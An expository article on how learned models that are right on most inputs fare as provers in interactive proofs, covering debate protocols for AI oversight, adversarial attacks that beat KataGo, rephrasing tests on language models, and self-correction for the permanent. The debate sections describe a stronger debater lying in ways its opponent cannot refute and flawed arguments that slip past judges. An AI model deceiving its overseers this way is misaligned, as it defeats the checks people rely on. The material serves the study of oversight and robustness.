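# Average-case and worst-case correctness of learned models that act as provers

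## Interactive proofs and models that are right on most inputs

In an interactive proof, a weak party, the verifier, checks the claim of a much stronger party, the prover, by asking it questions. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover and could not work out the answer alone. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a verifier running in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can check any claim that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if settling it directly would take exponentially long.

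AI researchers are interested in interactive proofs because a capable trained model, like the prover, gives answers that the people using it often cannot check. The theory assumes that the prover answers every question correctly, but training produces a model that is right on most inputs of the kind that appeared in training, and the verifier may ask about inputs that were rare or absent there. A model with an excellent test score can therefore fail to prove true statements. Under some protocols, the main one being debate between two models, its mistakes can also lead the verifier to accept false statements.

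*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with a standard example about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of them by a coin toss, scrambles its labels at random, and asks the prover which graph the scrambled copy came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled copy gives no information about which graph was picked, so the prover can only guess. The probability that a false claim passes 23 rounds is 1/2²³, about one in eight million.

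### Completeness and soundness

Write F*(x) for the correct answer to a problem x. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define the two guarantees of an interactive proof in this way:

- Completeness: there exists a prover P*, the honest prover, such that for every x the verifier, after questioning P*, accepts F*(x) as the answer with probability 1.
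- Soundness: for every prover P, every x and every wrong answer y, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s, a small number that they call the soundness error.

Other definitions let completeness fail now and then too, which changes little, since repeating the protocol shrinks both errors.

The quantifiers in these definitions matter more than the constants. Soundness covers every possible prover, including dishonest provers with unlimited computing power, provers that answer at random, and half-trained networks. Completeness covers only P*, whose strategy must work on every x. As Amit and colleagues point out, classical proof systems don't guarantee that an "almost honest" prover, which follows this strategy almost all the time, can convince the verifier.

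### Correctness on average

Machine learning instead measures correctness over a distribution μ of inputs, such as the one that supplied the training and test problems. A model is average-case correct with error δ if its answer to an input drawn from μ is wrong with probability at most δ. It is worst-case correct if it is right on every input. A held-out test set gives a good estimate of δ, but no test set of practical size can establish worst-case correctness on a large space of inputs.

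A small δ is weak evidence that any one answer is correct. Amit and colleagues give the example of a student whose language model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and has just answered 42 to a particular exam question. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) make the same distinction between training objectives, using a model that checks whether code meets its specification. Minimising the average loss produces a checker that is usually right on new code but that some code may still fool, whereas minimising the worst-case loss aims for a checker that no code is likely to fool. They would prefer the worst-case objective where safety is critical, but note that the average-case objective is far more common in practice.

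So a trained model does not meet the condition in the completeness guarantee. The theorem needs P*, correct on every question that any x can give rise to, and the developer has a model with error δ on μ. There is a further mismatch that is easier to overlook. The developer measured δ on problems, whereas the protocol's success depends on protocol queries, the questions that the verifier or another party puts to the prover while the claim is under examination. In the graph game the problem is a pair of graphs and the query is a scrambled copy of one of them. Queries may follow a distribution quite unlike μ. (One remedy is to train the model on the proof itself and measure how often it convinces the verifier, as Amit and colleagues do with what they call self-proving models.)

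### What a wrong answer damages

Suppose there is a single prover, and the verifier is a fixed algorithm with a proof of soundness. Soundness holds for every prover, including a trained model with any pattern of errors. The model's mistakes therefore cannot raise the chance of accepting a false claim above s, but they can make the verifier reject true claims. In the graph game, a model that identifies the scrambled graph correctly 99% of the time, independently in each round, passes all 23 rounds about 79% of the time, so the verifier rejects a true claim about 21% of the time.

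A designer can make the verifier tolerate occasional errors. If the verifier asks 100 questions and requires at least 90 correct answers, the same model passes almost every time, while a prover that can only guess passes with probability below 10⁻¹⁶. This works because the model answers correctly far more often than a guesser does, and because its errors here are independent.

Shu and colleagues have measured how often current models fail as provers. Their benchmark has 100 cases from 15 families of problems. In each case the claim is true, and the verifier would accept a false claim with probability at most 1/2²³. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol proved an average of 62 of the 100 cases, including 21 of the 40 that need several rounds of questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra proved about 41 and 9 respectively. Many of the failures had little to do with the mathematics. In an analysis of single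 runs on the 40 multi-round cases, Sol found the right method in eight cases that it still failed, and 43.8% of its failed runs involved mistakes in handling the protocol or the tools. Because the claims are all true, such failures lose a user time but do not leave the user believing something false.

These guarantees depend on a verifier that executes its checks exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical soundness assumes this, and that people reviewing a model's answer make mistakes. A language model acting as the verifier doesn't meet this requirement either. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones, so neither completeness nor soundness is guaranteed.

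Debate makes soundness depend on one of the provers, even if the verifier is perfect. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to compete in front of a human judge, each trying to expose the other's errors. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a formal version in which debater A defends a claim and debater B attacks it. Completeness requires that if the claim is true, A's honest strategy wins with high probability against every possible B. Soundness requires that if the claim is false, B's honest strategy wins with high probability against every possible A. A trained model playing B will sometimes fail to follow its honest strategy correctly, so soundness is no longer guaranteed regardless of what the provers do.

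In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts must be false too, and Bob has to identify a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After n splits, only a single number is in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

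If n = 100 and Alice's total is false, Bob must pick a false half 100 times in a row. Alice can make only one half false at each split, so if Bob picks the true half even once, she defends a true statement from then on and wins. A model playing Bob that chooses correctly 99% of the time, independently at each split, catches the false total in about 37% of debates, and the judge accepts it in the other 63%. Alice's errors can also make the judge reject a true total, because an honest Alice who miscounts one half gives Bob a false count to attack.

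In the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, no human judges the debates after training. Users trust A's output unless B points out a flaw, so they accept any flaw that B misses. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate may be unrealistic in assuming two equally able models, one of them truthful. Irving and colleagues had warned that if Alice is too strong, she may lie in ways Bob cannot refute, and they suggested using the same network for both sides. This evens out ability but does not help with obfuscated arguments, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as flawed arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

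### How errors add up

If the protocol asks q questions, each with marginal distribution μ, then each answer is wrong with probability at most δ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one answer is wrong is at most qδ, regardless of how the errors are related.

At δ = 1% and q = 100, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. The actual probability that all 100 answers are right depends on how the errors cluster. If errors are independent, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they always occur together, so that a run of the protocol is either entirely right or entirely wrong, it is 99%. Without knowing how errors cluster, a developer who wants all 100 answers right at least 95% of the time needs δ no larger than 0.05%.

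In the graph game, a model's errors may cluster on particular pairs of graphs, because every question about a pair is a scrambled copy of one of its two graphs. A model with 1% error over random pairs and random scramblings might be slightly unreliable on all pairs, or almost always wrong on one pair in a hundred and always right on the rest. In the second case, the verifier accepts 99% of true claims and almost never accepts the others, however often the user tries again.

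If the questions follow a distribution ν instead of μ, and no input is more than C times as likely under ν as under μ, then the error rate on ν is at most Cδ. This is because the error rate is a sum over inputs of the input's probability times the chance of a wrong answer on it, and replacing μ with ν multiplies each term by at most C. With δ = 1% and C = 10, the error rate on ν is at most 10%. With C = 100, the bound is 100%, so the test score no longer limits the error rate on ν. If the protocol can generate an input that μ never produces, no finite C satisfies the condition. Questions are off-distribution when ν gives some inputs so much more weight than μ does that the error rate on μ is a poor guide to the error rate on ν.

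For q such questions, the two bounds combine to qCδ. Cδ is a worst case, which the model reaches only if the extra weight falls exactly on the inputs it gets wrong. A shift unrelated to the model's weaknesses will usually cause fewer errors, but an opponent looking for those weaknesses may come close to the worst case.

### Where the questions come from

Protocol queries come from the verifier's random choices, from breaking a problem into parts, or from an opponent's choice. These three sources differ in how much a trainer can find out before anyone relies on the model.

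The verifier's random choices are the easiest to prepare for, because the trainer can run the verifier's program. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) defines a public-coin proof as one in which each message from the verifier is a uniformly random draw from some set, so a trainer can produce as many messages as needed before the model exists. In other protocols, a later question may depend on the model's earlier answers, so the trainer has to run the verifier against the model during training, as Amit and colleagues do in one of their methods. In both cases, the training questions can have the same distribution as the questions the protocol will use, and C is 1.

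Breaking a problem into parts also gives questions that a trainer can sample in advance, provided the rule for breaking it up is fixed. In amplification, a scheme related to debate that Irving and colleagues discuss, a person or a trained module splits a question into subquestions, the model answers them, and the answers are used to answer the original question. A test set of complete problems may contain few of the small, odd or artificial questions produced by three rounds of splitting, so the trainer should split problems from μ and train on the resulting subquestions. If later subquestions depend on earlier answers, their distribution changes as the model changes, and the trainer has to keep sampling.

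The trainer can sample questions from any available opponent, and self-play, in which copies of a model compete, does this throughout training. But the definition of debate requires the honest debater to win against every opponent, including ones that nobody has trained yet. Irving and colleagues also worried that training might go in circles, with both debaters learning to be honest, forgetting how to point out lies for lack of practice, and then losing for a while to a debater that has gone back to lying.

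The prime-counting game shows how much an opponent can do to C. Say the model plays Alice and has learned to count the primes below x for x uniform between 0 and some large N, with 1% error. The debate opens with such an x. The next question concerns x/2, which is uniform on the lower half of the range, so C = 2. If Bob disputes the lower part every time, the questions move on to x/4, x/8 and so forth, and C doubles at each step. By the seventh split it is 128 and the bound has gone. If Bob disputes the upper part every time, the questions concern x/2, 3x/4, 7x/8, and C never exceeds 2. The protocol and the model are the same in both debates. (Small counts happen to be easy, so a real model might do well on them anyway, but one would know that from arithmetic and not from δ.)

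### Random errors and fixed errors

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. For a given input x, let w(x) be the probability of a wrong answer. The error rate δ is the average of w(x) over μ. A model with w(x) = 1% on every input has δ = 1%, and so does a model with w(x) = 100% on one input in a hundred and 0% on the rest.

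If a model has an independent 1% chance of error each time it answers any question, asking each question five times with fresh randomness and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about one in 100,000. A protocol with 100 questions then fails about once in a thousand runs instead of 63 times in a hundred. If the errors are fixed to particular inputs, the majority answer on those inputs is wrong however many times the question is asked. When there are two possible answers and the error probability w(x) is between a half and one, voting makes an error more likely. Complexity theorists routinely repeat protocols and take majorities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do the same for human judgements that vary at random, but they model each judgement as an independent draw.

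Models make some errors that vary between runs and others that recur, and the recurring share is large. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave several models each of 1,171 problems eight times and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agree. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, the chance was 59% with reasoning mode off and 77% with it on. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it would be 11%. Agreement was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons that used the same model weights. Voting still helped somewhat. On a set of mathematics problems, taking the majority of eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap between a single answer's accuracy and perfect accuracy. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, reports a similar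 mixture of errors. About half of the misses on data-science tasks and about a third of those on reasoning tasks recurred in all three runs.

Asking other models instead of asking the same one again does not reliably correct fixed errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the Qwen and Llama families that *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while errors that recurred on every sample held steady or rose slightly. Human judges have the same problem. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training but worry about the systematic ones, and the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational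 Complexity Theory* notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

Fixed errors are also the ones an opponent can use. If the model fails on 1% of inputs drawn from μ, random questions from μ will hit a bad input once in a hundred tries on average. But an opponent that has found a bad input can ask about it in every game if the rules let it steer the questions there. The model's error rate on the questions that decide those games is then 100%.

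## Go programs: strong in ordinary play, beaten in chosen positions

Go is a board game in which Black and White take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The scoring normally includes a half point, which prevents draws, so in principle one side can force a win from any position.

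A Go program estimates which side would win a position under perfect play, and that estimate can serve as the claim in an interactive proof. If the claim is that White wins, an opponent can test it by playing Black against the program. Black's moves are the questions, the program's replies are the answers, and anyone can check the result by counting the final score. The honest prover is a perfect White player, who wins every winning position whatever Black does. The program only approximates that player. If it loses a position that White could have won, completeness has failed, because the claim was true and the program could not defend it. A win is weaker evidence, because the claim may be false and Black may have missed the refutation.

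The questions here come from an opponent's choice, the hardest of the three sources to prepare for.

### What self-play covers

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it in 2022. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimated chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations. Visits measure the size of this search and are roughly the number of positions it examines. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranks highest, and its estimates towards the results of the games.

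The training distribution μ therefore consists of positions that arise when KataGo plays itself. Both sides evaluate moves the same way, so a line of play that KataGo rates as bad seldom appears. If that rating is wrong, neither side exploits the mistake, and training does little to correct it.

KataGo's training gave reasons to expect it to be harder to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They also expected self-play to have already found the easy exploits and made KataGo immune to them. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

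### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. During a game, this attacker could only place stones or pass, but it could run KataGo's network on any position without seeing the network's weights. It played repeatedly against KataGo, which did not learn from the games, and the attacker learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers trained it first against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then the latest version with more and more search.

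The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

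So the researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a different strategy. The attacker places a group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Some of those estimates must already have been wrong, though a different opponent might never have exposed the error.

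This "cyclic" attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped the unpatched version, but it still lost most games. The attacker won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

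The attacker is bad at Go. It loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, yet it beats KataGo. No single scale of strength can describe these results, which matters for anyone using ratings or win rates as evidence of correctness.

Training the cyclic attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, but using the attack was much easier. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since repeated the attack against KataGo and four other strong programs. The attacker did less well against programs it had not been trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against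 ELF OpenGo.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited either weakness before. Over those years, strong players had mostly tested KataGo in the kinds of positions they reach themselves.

### Defending against it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from a list of positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The bound Cδ from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this helps. If an attacker reaches exactly the positions on the list, in the same proportions, each is at most 1,250 times as likely to be a starting point in the attacker's games as in self-play, so C is at most 1,250. Previously C had no limit, but even with this one, guaranteeing an error rate below 10% on the listed positions would take an overall error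 rate below 0.008%. In practice KataGo did far better on them than the bound guaranteed, because it was training on them directly. For rings that were not on the list, C could be as large as before.

Against a network from May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits and about 6% of games without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing power as before, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still attacked rings, but in a slightly different way.

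In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. For the first, they alternated over nine rounds between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of new attackers against each defended program. The 27% comes from their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the other figures come from the paper.

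| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Listed positions, December 2023 network | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Listed positions, December 2023 network | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Listed positions, December 2023 network | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Listed positions, May 2024 network | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | cyclic, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
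| Nine-round arms race | cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these search settings are above the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues take as the superhuman threshold for KataGo. (The transformer is weaker for the same amount of search, and they estimate that it reaches top human level at 32,768 visits.)

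With enough search, the final defended program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers the arms race had already produced. But the separately trained attacker, which had never seen the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the defended program's training compute. It rarely won at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make the program harder to attack. The final attacker of the series, trained with 26% of the defended program's compute, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

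To a human player, different rings look much the same and are about equally easy to defend against, but for the programs they are separate problems. KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, that the number of possible cyclic fights is combinatorially large because the ring can vary in size, the group inside it can be alive or dead, and the surrounding groups can have more or fewer liberties. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play explores them reasonably well. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from other fights does not seem to carry over to them. An attacker needs only one kind of ring that works, and it stops searching once it finds one.

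Before the transformer experiment, the developer had also blamed the convolutional design. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the network learned to pass counts of liberties from stone to stone, a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of cases. The developer was more than 70% confident that the main cause was this kind of network combined with a shortage of data. Since the transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, the shortage of data now looks like the more important factor. Tseng and colleagues likewise suspect self-play, in which a program faces only an opponent that plays as it does.

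The "gift" attack in the table is a cleaner example of a rule of thumb that is nearly always right. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier whole-board position. The attacker sets up a shape in which KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, and this rule then blocks the recapture. The developer notes that similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games, where the gift is harmless, and that in more than 99.9% of positions the exact version of the rule makes no difference. In the attacker's positions, the network's predictions stay the same when the rule changes, even though one of the network's inputs marks the forbidden moves. The error is only two or three moves deep, so search fixes it more easily than it fixes the cyclic errors.

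It may still be possible to make a Go program robust. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The main difficulty was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as the defence in the arms race. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training methods that maintain a population of different strategies, and defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

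### Language models

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because Go programs should be easy to defend. They are further ahead of people than most AI systems are, they train against an opponent from the start, and an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn. A language model accepts almost any text, so an attacker has far more places to look for a weakness. However, the Go attackers had unlimited practice against a program that never changed. An attacker has the same advantage against a language model whose weights are public, but a company that serves its model over the internet can limit queries and replace the model. The human victories in Go are a reason not to rely too much on these measures, since the winners had no special access to the programs they beat.

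Language models can be inconsistent even when nobody is attacking them and the questions change only slightly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

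Part of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row, which a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer achieves about 89% of the time. The same five models succeeded on every family when one success in four tries was enough, so many of their errors must vary from run to run, unlike KataGo's trouble with rings. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

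Each family of questions in the exam grew from one that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is not a random sample of easy questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, which announced the exam, reports that frontier models made significant progress over the previous six months. Unlike the Go attackers, the researchers did not search for variants that would defeat each particular model they tested.

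Small changes of wording can cause more errors than a model's accuracy on the original questions would suggest. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logic questions and four reformulations of each, using operations such as double negation. Most reformulations keep the original answer, and some reverse it. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. GPT-5.4 answered all five versions correctly for 86.6% of the questions, and GPT-5.4-mini for 60.3%. If errors were independent and equally common in every version, both figures would be about 95%. An opponent allowed to rephrase the questions would catch GPT-5.4-mini in a contradiction much more easily than GPT-5.4, even though the two models are equally accurate on the originals.

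More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's figure to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's unchanged. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on question families with nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on those about "all" and "some", where it kept answering that the matter could not be determined. Gu and Chen built their questions from templates, so these rates may not apply to ordinary conversation.

Newer models can be very consistent on other tests. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compares the probability a model gives for a claim when asked directly with the probability implied by its answers about separate cases. For example, the probability that a road is icy should equal the average of the probabilities of ice with and without snow, weighted by how likely each case is. On average, the two figures differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. These results are also averages,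 and no opponent searched for the cases with the largest gaps.

Training can remove some contradictions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to read a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. The original forecasts came from a separate system based on GPT-5.1 and often broke elementary rules of probability, for instance by giving an event and its opposite probabilities that did not add up to 100%. The revisions reduced the measured violations by 82% to 90% and the average squared error by 9.3%. A language model without the fine-tuning removed all the violations but increased the squared error by 4%, so consistency alone does not guarantee accuracy. The method also needs to see the related questions together before it settles on any answer, whereas a prover facing an opponent has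 to commit to each answer before it knows the next question.

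## The permanent: repairing a mostly correct prover with random queries

KataGo keeps losing cyclic fights partly because nobody knows how to convert such a position into a few ordinary positions whose answers together give the answer to the original. Some mathematical functions allow this kind of conversion for their inputs. The standard example is the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers, or matrix.

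The permanent of an n × n matrix A, written perm(A), is the sum of the products A(1, σ(1)) × ⋯ × A(n, σ(n)) over all permutations σ of 1, …, n, where A(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j. Each product contains exactly one entry from every row and every column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc.

The determinant has the same terms as the permanent, but half of them have a minus sign, which makes it easy to compute. Nobody knows a fast method for the permanent. If each row is a worker, each column is a job, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. A fast way to compute it would give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

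### The proof of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan

The protocol for the permanent in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) showed that interactive proofs can establish much more than ordinary written proofs. According to the paper, most complexity theorists before 1990 had thought otherwise. Shamir used the same technique for his theorem about polynomial memory.

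The prover claims that perm(A) = s, where A is an N × N matrix of zeros and ones. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p between N! and 2·N!. The true permanent is at most N!, so reducing it modulo p does not change it. The verifier keeps a list of claims, each giving a matrix and its supposed permanent. At the start, the list contains only the claim about A.

The verifier first expands the claim into claims about smaller matrices. Deleting the first row and the i-th column of an r × r matrix B leaves a smaller matrix Bᵢ, called a minor. The permanent of B equals the sum of b₁ᵢ · perm(Bᵢ) over the entries b₁ᵢ of its first row. The prover states the permanents of the minors, and the verifier uses them to compute this sum and checks that it equals the claimed permanent of B. If the claimed permanent is wrong but the check passes, the prover must have misstated the permanent of at least one minor.

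Expanding repeatedly would produce about N! claims, so the verifier merges them. To merge two claims about r × r matrices, perm(C) = c and perm(D) = d, it uses the line of matrices C + x(D − C), which passes through C at x = 0 and D at x = 1. Along this line the permanent is a polynomial f(x) of degree at most r, because each product in the permanent has r factors, each of degree at most 1 in x. The prover sends a polynomial g and claims that it equals f. The verifier checks that g(0) = c and g(1) = d, picks a random number a from 0 to p − 1, and replaces both claims with the single claim that perm(C + a(D − C)) = g(a).

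If either of the two claims is false, g differs from f at 0 or at 1. Two different polynomials of degree at most r agree at no more than r points, so the new claim is true with probability at most r/p. By merging claims, the verifier gets back to one claim, now about a matrix with one fewer row and column. The process ends with a 1 × 1 matrix. Its permanent is its only entry, which the verifier compares with the claim. Over the whole protocol, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below N³/p. For a 10 × 10 matrix, that is less than one in 3,600.

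The steps work for any matrix modulo any prime, so a small example can illustrate them. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and work modulo 7. The permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, which leaves remainder 3. Suppose the prover claims 5. The true minors, 4 and 3, would give 3, so the prover must misreport at least one. Suppose it reports 4 and 4, which match its claim because 1·4 + 2·4 = 12 leaves remainder 5. On the line between the minors, the true permanent is 4 − x. The prover must give a polynomial of degree at most 1 that equals 4 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so it can only give the constant 4. This agrees with 4 − x only at x = 0, so the verifier catches the error unless it randomly picks a = 0, which has probability 1/7.

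### What the verifier asks about

An honest prover only needs to be able to compute permanents. Lund and colleagues note that the verifier can ask for the value of f at r + 1 points and work out the polynomial from those values. For a 10 × 10 matrix, the verifier asks for 384 permanents in this version of the protocol. By the union bound, an error rate of at most 0.013% on these questions guarantees that a model gets all of them right at least 95% of the time.

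The questions also involve unusual matrices. Suppose the model learned from matrices of zeros and ones. The first minors also contain only zeros and ones, so they resemble the training data. The first two minors differ in just one column, so on the line between them, eight of the nine columns still contain zeros and ones. The remaining column can contain x and 1 − x, which modulo p are usually seven-digit numbers. Later merges mix in more minors. The training set has no matrices like these, and they are just as unusual among uniformly random matrices modulo p, which hardly ever contain a 0 or a 1. So a low error rate on the training matrices or on uniformly random ones gives no useful bound on the error rate on these questions.

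A trainer could run the protocol on many sample matrices and train the prover on the resulting questions. That would help with typical matrices, but the completeness guarantee covers every matrix.

### Asking about random matrices instead

A program that correctly computes the permanent of most uniformly random matrices can be used to compute the permanent of any matrix. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, trace this method to Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum, who wanted to use powerful computers without revealing the question to them. Richard Lipton then stated it for polynomials and pointed out that it applies to the permanent.

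Let P be a program that gives the wrong permanent for a fraction δ of all n × n matrices modulo p. We want perm(A) for one particular A, which P may well get wrong. Choose a matrix R uniformly at random and consider f(t) = perm(A + tR). As before, this is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, and f(0) is the permanent we want. Any n + 1 values determine such a polynomial. So instead of asking P about A, ask it about A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (n + 1)R, find the polynomial through its answers, and evaluate that polynomial at 0. (The prime must be larger than n + 1, so that these values of t are all different and none is zero.)

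Each of these matrices, taken alone, is uniformly random. For a fixed nonzero t, any matrix B comes from exactly one choice of R, namely (B − A)/t, so every B is equally likely. P is therefore wrong on each question with probability δ. The questions are not independent, since they all use the same R, but the union bound doesn't require independence. The procedure therefore fails with probability at most (n + 1)δ, as *Lecture 16* (Sudan, Redlich and Saraf, 2007) shows for polynomials in general. *Lecture 14* (Rao, 2020) states the usual condition that δ is at most 1/(3(n + 1)), which makes the answer right with probability at least 2/3 for every A.

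This probability is over the choice of R, and A can be any matrix. Repeating the procedure therefore helps even if P's errors are fixed, because each attempt uses a new R and so queries P on different matrices. With n = 10 and δ = 1%, one attempt fails at most 11% of the time. The majority answer from 15 attempts is wrong less than once in 10,000 times, even if P always gives the same wrong answer on A itself.

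A scrambled copy in the graph game is still the same graph underneath, whereas A + tR, taken alone, carries no trace of A.

### A worked example, with a mistake

Take the same A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let R have rows (2, 5) and (1, 3). All numbers in the table are modulo 7.

| t | Rows of A + tR | Correct permanent | Answers of a faulty program |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | (3, 0), (4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
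| 2 | (5, 5), (5, 3) | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, 3), (6, 6) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | (2, 1), (0, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | (4, 6), (1, 5) | 5 | 5 |

For any polynomial of degree at most 2, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). The correct values give 3·0 − 3·5 + 4 = −11 ≡ 3 (mod 7), which is perm(A). The faulty program returns 6 instead of 5 at t = 2, so the formula gives −14 ≡ 0 (mod 7). We cannot detect the error from three values alone, because some polynomial of degree at most 2 passes through any three points.

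A fourth value reveals the error, since no such polynomial passes through 0, 6, 4 and 4. But it does not show which value is wrong. Leaving out one value at a time gives four different answers for perm(A): 0, 1, 2 and 3.

A fifth value is enough to identify the polynomial. The polynomial 3 + 4t² matches the program's answers at t = 1, 3, 4 and 5. Any other polynomial of degree at most 2 that matched four of the five answers would agree with this one in at least three places, but two different polynomials of that degree agree in at most two. So if the program made at most one mistake, the polynomial is 3 + 4t² and perm(A) is 3.

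In general, m values of a polynomial of degree n are enough to correct up to (m − n − 1)/2 mistakes. Engineers use the same principle to recover damaged data from discs and radio signals. An algorithm by Elwyn Berlekamp and Lloyd Welch finds the polynomial without trying every subset of values. *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) was among the first papers to develop self-correction for polynomials along these lines.

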